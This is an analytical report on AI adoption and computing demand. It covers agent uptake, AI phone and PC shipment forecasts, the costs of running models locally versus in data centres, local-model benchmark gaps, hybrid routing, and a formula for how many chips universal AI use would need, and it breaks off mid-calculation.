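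AI has gone furthest into daily work in programming. In May 2025, Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposals to change a project) associated with AI agents on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. By March 2026 there were 2.3 million a month. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells one of these agents, but the increase is too large to be explained by how Microsoft presents the data. If most programmers on a team use agents, managers will set deadlines to match, and programmers will need AI to keep up.

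Companies are also spending heavily on AI. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of businesses' demand for AI, while revenue from Google Search grew by 12 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The cloud figure includes ordinary computing services and chips rented to other AI companies, so it overstates what ordinary businesses spend on AI. Their need for AI may also be less firm than the growth implies. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told the Big Technology event that companies' demand for AI was growing faster than the cost of running the models was falling. He expects companies to reserve the most expensive models for managing and reviewing work, and to use cheaper ones for most of the work. Customers who can switch between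 models still need AI, but not any particular model, and they will use less of the expensive kind when its price rises.

### From chat to agents

Only a small share of the people who use AI use agents so far. The earlier estimate of 10 to 20 million agent users came from Brockman at the same event in June 2026, and it amounts to 1 or 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users at the time. It is the best public estimate, but it is rough, because he didn't define an agent or give a source, and he was arguing that the world will never have enough computing power.

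The number has probably risen since. On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that can take on continuing responsibilities, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers on its standard paid plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or keep watching for apartments that fit a budget. Many of ChatGPT's paying subscribers can now have one, though the company's list of eligible plans doesn't include Go, its cheapest.

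Few people have let AI do their shopping so far. On Black Friday in November 2026, AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of payments, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). An agent that saves someone money on a television is also a convenience, and someone who lost it would go back to checking prices. People could become more dependent if they left an agent to keep track of their bills, appointments and deadlines. If they then lost the agent, they would miss payments, at least until they started keeping track again themselves.

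The few people who use agents may still account for much of the demand for chips. If each agent user consumes a hundred times as many tokens as someone who only chats, 15 million agent users generate more demand than a billion chat users. Google's figures are some evidence of this. Traffic through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, as Rijo reports. It had grown by 40 per cent in three months, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year, while the Gemini app's users grew by about 54 per cent over a year. API traffic is growing much faster than the number of people who use AI, though the API serves many kinds of software besides agents.

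### Phones that can run generative AI

None of these services needs an NPU in the user's phone, but phone makers put a faster one into each new generation. In June, Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecast that 45 per cent of phones shipped in 2026 would be able to run generative AI, up from 36 per cent in 2025, and that the share would pass half in 2027.

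A rise from 36 to 45 per cent sounds like a quarter more AI phones. But Counterpoint Research also expected the shortage of memory chips to cut total shipments by 13.9 per cent, to 1.08 billion, which implies about 1.25 billion the year before. The calculation is then:

2025: 36% × 1,254 million = 452 million AI-capable phones

2026: 45% × 1,080 million = 486 million AI-capable phones

Shipments of AI phones rise by only 34 million, or less than 8 per cent, while shipments of all other phones fall from about 803 million to 594 million. If manufacturers had shipped no extra AI phones, the AI share would still have risen to almost 42 per cent because there were fewer cheap phones. Nearly two thirds of the rise in the share comes from the shrinking market.

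The counts also depend on what each research firm calls a generative AI phone. IDC requires an NPU that can perform at least 30 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TelecomLead's *Generative AI smartphone forecast to reach 234 mn*. Gartner (2025) requires an NPU that can run small language models, and it includes some phones that cost less than $350. Counterpoint Research counts phones built to run generative features on the device. Its *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) separately reports more than 250 million older phones that received a limited set of those features through software updates.

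| Millions of phones | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 234 | 405 | | 2024 |
| Gartner | 260 | 369 | 559 | September 2025 |
| Counterpoint Research | | 452 | 486 | June 2026 |

The highest figure for 2025 is 22 per cent above the lowest. A minimum NPU speed is easy to apply as a test, but it leaves out memory, and a phone with a fast NPU and too little memory can't hold a useful model. Gartner's definition is closer to what buyers care about, but the company applies it inconsistently. It defines generative AI phones as having an NPU, then forecasts that only 41 per cent of basic generative AI phones would have an NPU in 2025.

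Gartner made its forecast of 559 million before the memory shortage became severe, which probably explains much of the difference from Counterpoint Research's later, lower figure. IDC's 2024 forecast of 912 million AI phones in 2028 looks even more optimistic now. That would be 84 per cent of all the phones that Counterpoint Research expected manufacturers to ship in 2026.

Under any of the definitions, most phones in use are still not AI phones. In October 2025, Counterpoint Research expected cumulative AI phone shipments to pass a billion by the third quarter of 2026. Even if shipments reached that number and all of those phones still work, they make up only about a fifth of the 4.7 billion smartphones in use.

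The ability to run generative AI is now standard in phones with a wholesale price above $400, but Tarun Pathak, Counterpoint Research's research director, finds that it "has yet to give consumers a compelling reason to upgrade". He also finds that clearly more phones can run generative AI than are regularly used for it. Counterpoint had earlier found that writing was the most common use and that most phones offered nearly identical features. Manufacturers still hope that AI will help them sell phones at higher prices. They are adding it to mid-range models to keep people replacing their phones while memory costs push prices up, according to Wang (2026), in *AI phones could exceed half of smartphone shipments by 2027*.

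### AI PCs

The figures for PCs have the same weaknesses. In August 2025 Gartner forecast that manufacturers would ship 77.8 million AI PCs that year, 31 per cent of all PCs, and about 143 million in 2026, or 55 per cent. Gartner counts any PC with an NPU as an AI PC. Microsoft's standard for what it calls Copilot+ PCs is much stricter, requiring an NPU that performs at least 40 trillion operations a second. The NPUs in Intel's first chips for AI PCs, released in late 2023, perform about 11 trillion, so Gartner counts a laptop with one of these chips even though it cannot run Microsoft's main AI features for Windows.

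The memory shortage affects PCs too. Gartner's forecast implied sales of about 262 million PCs in 2026, including 65 million more AI PCs than in 2025. If total sales were a tenth below that forecast and the AI share still reached 55 per cent, AI PC sales would rise by about 51 million instead. That gain would be larger than the one for phones, because NPUs reached PCs later and Intel, AMD and Qualcomm now include them in most new laptop processors.

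There is little sign that people buy PCs for the NPU. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave owners of old PCs a reason unrelated to AI to replace them. In January 2026 Dell's head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, told PC Gamer that consumers are "not buying based on AI" and that AI probably confuses them more than it helps them, even though every product Dell was announcing that day had an NPU.

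### Glasses, cars, robots and home computers

Smart glasses have sold best among the newer devices. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, up from about 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined. Smartphones still outsold these glasses by about 180 to 1. The glasses also take photographs and play music, so it isn't clear how many people bought them for the AI assistant.

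Devices that offered little except AI have done badly. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 badge that people talked to in place of a phone, shipped about 10,000 units by the summer of 2024, according to The Verge, and for a time returns outnumbered new sales. Humane shut down the service in February 2025, and the pins stopped working. People who already had a phone gained very little from carrying a second device to use a similar assistant.

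Many cars contain powerful AI chips for driver assistance. Tesla delivered 1.64 million cars in 2025, all with its own AI computer built in. But by the end of that year, only about 1.1 million customers had paid for its most advanced driving software, equal to roughly an eighth of all the cars it had ever delivered. Most owners got the chip with the car but did not think the software was worth its price.

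Humanoid robots hardly affect chip demand yet. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Home computers built for AI are also a niche. In October 2025, Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine that can run fairly large models, for $3,999, a price that makes it a tool for programmers and researchers. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales for it.

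Other AI products in the home are much more common. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a third of American adults have a smart speaker, a fifth have a doorbell with AI features and a tenth have a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features. Most smart speakers send the user's request to a data centre and contain only enough computing power to recognise a few words.

### Will a decisive use come?

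Optimists can point to GPS receivers and good cameras, which manufacturers put into smartphones before other companies found the uses that made them indispensable. NPUs may be at the same stage. If so, bundling them into devices helps, because developers will only write apps for NPUs once enough people have them.

In 2008, a developer who needed a phone's location had no substitute for its GPS receiver. Someone writing an AI app today can send requests to a data centre instead of using the phone's AI chip, or NPU, and the app will work on nearly every smartphone, including cheap ones. NPUs will become necessary only if they offer something a data centre can't, such as privacy or offline use, and people care enough about it to buy a new phone. So far, buyers have shown little interest in the AI features themselves, which suggests that NPUs are spreading because they come bundled with new devices.

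Apple's rebuilt Siri is the most important current test of that view. Apple designed the new voice assistant, which Google's Gemini models support, to hold a conversation, draw on what is stored on the phone and manage daily tasks. Counterpoint Research reported in June 2026 that early reviews of the test version were positive. Pathak thought the new Siri could help support another round of iPhone upgrades if iOS 27, the iPhone's new software, delivered what Apple had promised.

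Strong iPhone sales alone would be little evidence that people depend on AI. Apple's shipments rose in 2025 even though it postponed an earlier version of the improved Siri that March. Weak sales would also be hard to interpret, because the memory shortage is raising prices and leading people to keep their phones longer.

A better test would compare owners of the iPhone 15 with owners of the iPhone 15 Pro. Apple released both on the same day in September 2023, but only the Pro can run the AI features that Apple has introduced since. If the new Siri has the same requirement, owners of the ordinary iPhone 15 will have to buy a new phone to get it, while Pro owners can have it free. Pro owners tend to be richer and to upgrade sooner, so the test should measure how the difference between the groups' replacement rates changes once the new Siri is out. If owners of the ordinary model start replacing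 their phones faster relative to Pro owners, AI is leading people to buy phones. Apple and the mobile operators have the data to check this, but they don't normally publish it.

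## Will AI run on people's own devices or in data centres?

An iPhone 15 Pro can run an AI model, but only a small one. Running a model on the user's own device, called local inference, requires enough memory to hold the model's weights and enough memory bandwidth to read them quickly. Phones and laptops have far less of both than data-centre accelerators, and they sit idle for most of the day. But local inference is private and works offline, and small models have improved rapidly.

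### The memory limit

To run a model, a device needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Developers can shrink it by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantising. At about 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 38 gigabytes, which fits in an expensive laptop but not in a phone.

Speed is the other problem, because the chip has to read all the weights again for each token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that this leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. For a single user, the speed therefore has a simple ceiling:

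tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) works through a calculation for a 70-billion-weight model on a laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip, and the table adds the same calculation for an iPhone 16 Pro.

| Device | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Model at 4 bits | Gigabytes read per token | Most tokens per second |
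|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 70 billion weights | 38 | 88 |
| M4 Max laptop | 400 | 70 billion weights | 38 | 10.5 |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 | 70 billion weights | 38 | 1.6, if it fitted |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 | 4 billion weights | 2.2 | 27 |

Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read and fast enough for chat. But many models now generate long reasoning before they answer. At that speed, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would delay the answer by more than eight minutes.

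A faster NPU does little to raise this ceiling. Apple's M5 chips have new units for AI arithmetic in every graphics core, and *BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026) describes software that uses them. The software processed prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as a popular alternative, because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together and so needs to read the weights only once. The new units did not speed up writing the reply. The NPU speeds that IDC and Microsoft use to define AI phones and PCs are therefore a poor guide to how fast a device can generate text.

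Long conversations slow the device further. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and it reads the whole cache for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes up 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes after 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the laptop would have to read 81 gigabytes for each new token, and its maximum speed would fall from 10.5 tokens a second to about 5.

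Some models, called mixtures of experts, avoid part of the problem by using only a small share of their weights for each token. Dense models use all of them. On a computer with an M5 Pro chip, Waschkowski and colleagues got 18 tokens a second from a dense model with 27 billion weights, and 110 from a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights that uses 3 billion per token. The computer reads about a ninth as many weights per token for the second model but runs it only about six times as fast, because some of the work for each token doesn't shrink.

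However, the whole model has to be in memory, because the next token may need different weights. On the iPhone, reading 3 billion weights per token would allow about 37 tokens a second, but all 35 billion would take up about 19 gigabytes, and the phone has 8. Meta built a dense model for devices with 32 gigabytes of memory. Its engineers report in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) that they chose this design because, with memory fixed, a dense model made two to two and a half times better use of the computing power spent on training than a sparse one.

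Another trick is to have a very small model guess the next several tokens and let the main model check them all while reading its weights only once. Vinjam and Narukulla put the speedup at two to three times. That is enough to run a 70-billion-weight model comfortably on a good laptop, but not on a phone.

An iPhone 16 Pro can run a small AI model, but slowly and less accurately than a desktop computer. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran a 4-billion-weight model on the phone. A query took 37 seconds on average, while the phone's main chip drew 9.5 watts. Each query therefore used about 0.1 watt-hours, so about 140 queries would empty the battery even with the screen off. The phone answered 38 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 44.5 per cent for the same model on a desktop Mac, partly because the phone had so little memory to spare.

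### What sharing does to the cost

A data centre has the same memory problem, but it can spread the problem over many users by processing their queries in batches. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect on Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100. When they raised the number of simultaneous queries from 1 to 64, the chip's power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per query fell by a factor of 12 for one model and 20 for another.

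The cost of the chip falls in the same way. Suppose someone pays $4,000 for a laptop, keeps it for five years and has it generate text for an hour a day at 10 tokens a second. Vinjam and Narukulla price an H100 system at $35,000 and estimate that it can serve 32 users at 85 tokens a second each. Suppose it also lasts five years and is busy half the time. The electricity figures are based on the laptop drawing 40 watts, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the H100 drawing 1,000 watts around the clock, at 8.5 cents.

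| | Laptop with one user | H100 with 32 users |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4,000 | $35,000 |
| Tokens per second in total | 10 | 2,720 |
| Busy hours per day | 1 | 12 |
| Tokens in five years | 66 million | 214 billion |
| Hardware cost per million tokens | $61 | $0.16 |
| Electricity cost per million tokens | $0.19 | $0.02 |

The H100 costs nearly nine times as much as the laptop but gives each user more than eight times the speed, so these differences almost cancel. Nearly all of the gap in hardware cost per token comes from sharing. The H100 serves 32 people at once and is busy for twelve times as many hours, which together make a 384-fold difference. Even if the laptop generated text day and night, its hardware would cost about $2.50 per million tokens.

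The estimate of 85 tokens a second is a little high, because the H100 must read 32 caches as well as the weights. With about 1,250 tokens in each conversation, the formula gives a maximum of 66 tokens a second, which raises the total cost from 18 to 23 cents but hardly affects the comparison.

Many people would buy the laptop anyway, so running AI on it would cost them only the electricity. That comes to 19 cents per million tokens, about the same as the total cost of using the shared chip. But a laptop that can hold 38 gigabytes of weights needs more memory than most people would otherwise choose. If the extra memory cost $800, it would add about $12 per million tokens.

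Vinjam and Narukulla favour local inference and argue that it would also save about 19 terawatt-hours of energy a year for a billion users. However, their figures per query contain a mistake that reverses the result. They put one user's share of an H100 at 21 watts for 17.6 seconds, or 0.10 watt-hours, but then wrongly multiply that share by 32 users. Without the mistake, the H100 uses about a fifth of the 0.52 watt-hours their laptop uses for the same query. Cooling and the rest of the server would add to the data centre's figure, but probably not enough to multiply it by five.

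Sharing works less well for agents, because each user needs a separate cache. Once an H100 has loaded the model's 38 gigabytes of weights, it has 42 gigabytes of memory left. That is enough for about thirty people with 4,000-token conversations, but not quite enough for one agent working with 128,000 tokens. Operators can spread a model over several chips, and Patel and Singh describe newer models with caches roughly a tenth the size. Even so, an agent on a long task takes up much more of a chip than a person chatting.

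### Reasons to run a model locally

There are also reasons besides cost to run AI locally. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, point out that hospitals and banks may break privacy law if they send patient notes or transactions to someone else's data centre. A local model also works when a connection is slow or missing, as can happen in rural areas, on underground trains and after disasters. And once a model is on a user's laptop, nobody can withdraw it in the way the US government withdrew Fable 5.

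These are good reasons to avoid a distant data centre, but not all of them require a chip for each person. A hospital could buy one server and share it among its staff, which would keep the data in the building and still allow batching. The case for a personal device is strongest for individuals who want privacy or often lack a connection.

Running a model locally has a limited advantage in response time, because it avoids the trip across the network but generates text more slowly. In August 2026 Scott Chacon, a co-founder of the software company GitButler, compared six local models on a $5,000 laptop with two leading cloud models. GitButler's *Local Model Performance on an M5 Max* reports that the fastest local model answered simple factual questions in 0.6 seconds, while the cloud models took 2.7 and 6.1. The cloud models were faster at fixing bugs in a small program. Anthropic's Opus 5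 took 13 seconds on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 33, while the fastest local model, Muse Glimmer, took 85 and the others took about two to three and a half minutes.

Chacon estimated that the local tests used about 10 cents of electricity, and that the same work in the cloud would have cost $10 to $20. But that compares a small open model with a much better one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the data-centre price of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models Chacon ran on the laptop, as 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written in August 2025. At those prices, the 6 million tokens read and 1 million written in Chacon's tests would have cost $1.50. Saving $1.40 a night would take about two years to cover an extra $1,000 spent on a laptop.

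### How many questions can a local model answer?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tried to measure how much of data centres' work local models could take over. They collected just over a million single-turn queries, or questions that get only one reply. About half were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, mostly in science and mathematics, and the remaining 38,500 or so came from two sets of difficult exam questions.

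They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, including Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. The hardware ranged from a Mac with an M4 Max chip to data-centre accelerators. For the chat prompts, another AI model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the researchers counted a win or a tie as a success. For the other questions, they checked the answers against known solutions.

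| Year | Best local model | Hardware | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% |

The success rate tripled in two years. The study's main measure, accuracy per watt of power the chip draws, improved by a factor of 5.3. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. But on the same models, the B200 still achieved 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt, even when it served only one query at a time.

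Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the 71.3 per cent as the rate at which local models match or beat frontier models, the most capable ones available. That description is generous, because only the chat prompts involved a comparison with another model, and it was an open-weight one that scored below the leading closed models on the other questions. For those other questions, the figure is the share of correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model at the time, averaged 80.3 per cent over the same four sets of questions, so the best local model was about 8 or 9 points behind. The paper's headline figure of 88.7 per cent is even more generous, because it is the share of queries that at least one local model got right, and a user can't know in advance which model that will be.

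Most people also cannot run the best local model, GPT-OSS-120B, which takes up 65 gigabytes. The Mac in the study had 128 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, succeeded on 57.5 per cent of the queries. The results still support local inference for everyday requests, such as help with an email, since GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89 per cent of the chat prompts, compared with 65 per cent of the reasoning problems.

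### Why long tasks are harder

An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the agent never recovers from an error, it finishes a hundred-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, that falls to less than 5 per cent. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but a small difference in the quality of single answers can still become a large one over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, lists accumulating error among the problems that single-step tests cannot detect.

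Success rates can fall steeply as tasks get longer, even for models in data centres. In one set of simulated physical tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 per cent on the shortest versions to 7 per cent on the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96 to 4 per cent. Newer models would do better, but they also have to complete every step to succeed.

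Long tasks also give the model more text to work with, such as files, search results and earlier attempts. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents with increasing amounts of this text. Open-weight and frontier models did about equally well with 8,000 tokens, but a gap appeared at around 32,000, and with longer text the frontier models were two to three times as accurate. Some of the open-weight models tested were far too large for a laptop, so the gap is probably wider for models that run locally.

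Muse Glimmer illustrates the difference because it was tested in both ways. On Chacon's 22 short problems it passed 93 per cent of its runs, against 94 and 95 per cent for the two cloud models. It is far behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of much longer tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. The first two scores below come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and Meta published the others. All five models used the same software for issuing commands.

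| Model | Where it runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Data centre | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Data centre | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Laptop or gaming PC | 60.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Laptop or gaming PC | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop or gaming PC | 43.4% |

The best of the three local models fails about three times as often as the frontier models. It would also be slow. Opus 5.5 used about 270,000 tokens per task, took a little over six minutes and cost 50 cents. If a tenth of those tokens were output, Qwen3.6-27B would take 25 minutes to write them and up to 8 more to read the rest, at the speeds Waschkowski and colleagues measured.

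Even large open-weight models do poorly on harder tasks. In the first results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, the best closed models completed about 34 per cent of tasks, while the open-weight GLM 5.2 completed 5 per cent. GLM 5.2 has 753 billion weights, too many for any laptop to hold.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested some agent tasks and found a difference in accuracy of only about two points between local and data-centre hardware. But they ran the same model on both, so the result shows that a Mac can run an agent nearly as accurately as a data-centre server, at a twelfth of the speed or less. It doesn't measure how much worse that agent is than the best one in the cloud.

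### How far behind are local models?

The gap looks smaller when measured in months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model running on a single top gaming GPU could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

AI models that run on laptops have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes of memory, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that combines several difficult tests. The score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the most expensive MacBook gained no memory in that time. In August 2026 the investor Tunguz reported a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B, one point above GLM 5.2, a model about 28 times its size.

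*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows that the top closed model had already scored 60 by June and that GPT-5.4 reached at least 51 in about March. That puts the laptop model roughly five months behind. The true lag is probably longer because, as Epoch AI warns, developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The Terminal-Bench results also suggest a longer lag.

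Whether such a lag matters depends on the task. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as scheduling, summarising and calling other software. It cites a model with 4 billion weights that performs about as well as the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 on tests of finding information and using tools. But it says small models remain well behind large ones in open-ended scientific reasoning and loosely specified programming.

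This argument is plausible for an agent that watches for apartments or keeps a calendar, but weaker for one that handles money, because an occasional error is costly. Muse Glimmer completed only 23.5 per cent of the tasks in a banking test, the best score of the three local models that Meta compared. The gap is large in programming, where people have used agents most heavily so far.

### Mainframes and personal computers

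Supporters of local inference often compare today's data centres with the mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s, which many people shared through terminals before personal computers took over most of the work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that computing per watt doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, and that personal computers succeeded once they could meet people's needs within the power available on a desk, even though they didn't outperform mainframes. By that standard, a local model that handles most everyday questions is already good enough to take over some of the work of data centres.

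The comparison with mainframes fails because moving AI from data centres to people's own devices would give up a much larger saving than moving work from mainframes to personal computers did. A mainframe divided its processor's time among its users, so each additional user left less for the others. A data-centre accelerator can process many users' requests together in a batch, so each additional user adds very little to the cost, up to a point.

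Mainframes were also inconvenient to use. Someone with a personal computer and a spreadsheet could change a figure and see the result at once, without waiting for a turn on the company's machine. People can already use a chatbot in a data centre from their phones, and it usually answers within seconds, so a local model adds less convenience than the personal computer did. Email, documents and photographs also later moved from personal computers into data centres, even though the computers could handle them well, because people wanted to share them and open them on any device.

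The other difference is how quickly people's needs grow. A spreadsheet that was fast enough in 1985 was still useful in 1990. If people are satisfied with an AI system that drafts emails and answers questions, local models will become good enough and stay that way, but if they keep wanting the best agent available, local models will always be some months behind. Both kinds of demand exist, so work will probably be split between devices and data centres. The memory shortage could delay even that, because it has made memory expensive and larger local models need more of it.

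### Sending only the hard requests away

Some products already divide the work between the device and the data centre. Chen and colleagues describe Apple Intelligence, which runs a request on the iPhone, iPad or Mac when it can and sends more demanding ones to Apple's private cloud. Google's Gemini Nano, with versions of 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights, runs on Android phones such as the Pixel 8 Pro and handles small tasks that need a quick response.

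A hybrid system needs a router, a program that decides where to send each query. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one with 80 million queries in a day. The router could choose among four small models on a Mac or send the query to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre accelerator that served 16 queries at once. The savings are relative to sending every query to the large model.

| Router | Energy saved | Computing saved | Cost saved |
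|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The savings are large even with a mediocre router, but the researchers acknowledge that they come mostly from using a smaller model. A data centre could also run the same four models, and would probably save more by running them in large batches. The cost figures even use cloud companies' prices for those models. The simulation therefore strongly supports sending easy questions to small models, but gives much weaker support for running those models on people's own devices.

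Requests that are both private and difficult are also hard to route. A person may need a frontier model for advice on a complicated medical history but would rather not send that history off their device. Vinjam and Narukulla point out that two well-known routing systems, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, weigh quality against cost but ignore where the data may go.

A device and a data centre can also share the work on a single request. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a system called Minions, in which a small model on the device does the light processing and a frontier model does the harder reasoning. In another method, the device predicts several tokens at a time and the cloud checks them. Chen and colleagues add a third location, a server at a mobile base station or on a company's premises. It is close enough to users to respond quickly and serves enough of them to batch their requests, but it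 has much less memory than a data centre.

Hybrid systems may move most requests onto people's devices but leave most of the work in data centres. Suppose a phone handles chats of 1,000 tokens each, and a data centre handles agent tasks of 270,000 tokens each, as in the Terminal-Bench results. If 99 of every 100 requests are chats, the phone processes 99,000 of 369,000 tokens, or 27 per cent. If 90 of every 100 are chats, the phone's share falls to 3 per cent.

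## How many chips would universal use of AI require?

If everyone in the world asked a chatbot a few questions a day, fewer than half a million of the data-centre chips that Nvidia was selling in 2025 could answer them. If everyone instead had an agent working day and night, the world could need billions of those chips. Both estimates use the same formula, and nearly all of the difference comes from how much text the AI reads and writes.

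### The formula

To find how many chips a shared service needs, divide the tokens its users want by the tokens one chip can deliver:

chips = users × tokens per user per day ÷ (tokens per chip per second × 86,400 × utilisation)

A chip that can generate 1,000 tokens a second and does useful work for half of the 86,400 seconds in a day generates about 43 million tokens a day. If each person uses 10,000 tokens a day, that chip serves about 4,300 people.

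The formula also needs allowances for peak hours and for training. Like power companies, AI operators have to build for the busiest hour. They also use many of their chips to train and test models, and those chips aren't available to users. With both allowances, the formula becomes:

chips = users × tokens per user per day × peak ratio ÷ (tokens per chip per second × 86,400 × utilisation × serving share)

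The peak ratio is the traffic in the busiest hour divided by average hourly traffic, and the serving share is the share of chips that answer users. Utilisation here means the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work in the busiest hour, because the peak ratio already accounts for quieter hours.

AI companies publish little about these three inputs. The estimates below assume a peak ratio of 2, a utilisation of 80 per cent and a serving share of 50 per cent, which together multiply the number of chips needed by five. A peak ratio of 2 may be too high for a worldwide service, since it is always daytime somewhere. But peaks still cause problems. By May 2026 Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas during busy hours, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The serving share could be much lower than half. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye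 (2026) assume for their revenue estimate that 20 per cent of computing power serves paying customers, though they call that figure conservative.

The estimates use the whole world population, roughly 8 billion, as the number of users. That is high, because the threshold suggested earlier for near-universal use, nine in ten adults, would mean a little over 5 billion users.

### How much computing power exists

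In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's data-centre accelerators at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. They needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI tries to count every chip delivered, including those not yet running, and doesn't subtract retired chips. It leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its chips for self-driving cars.

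A later estimate implies a larger total of about 21 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI estimated that there were 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, and that they made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Each of these chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Li, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates that total computing power rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it grows by the same factor over the whole of 2026, the world will have 40 to 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The comparisons below use 50 million.

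The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July.

Much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips. In the third quarter of 2024, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 559,000 TPUs, with the computing power of 183,000 H100s, according to sales data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is about 43 per cent more chips, with eleven times the total computing power.

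For agents, even H100-equivalents understate the improvement, because they leave out memory. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) measures chips with an index that also covers memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The gain came largely from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

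### How many tokens the chips can write

Another input to the formula is the number of tokens a chip can generate per second. To estimate it, Epoch AI assumed that all 3.4 million Blackwell chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model that uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. The chips come in racks of 72, linked so that they can work as one machine.

As on a laptop, arithmetic speed limits how fast a rack reads prompts, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes answers. Suppose that a number of users, B, each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack would need about:

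arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

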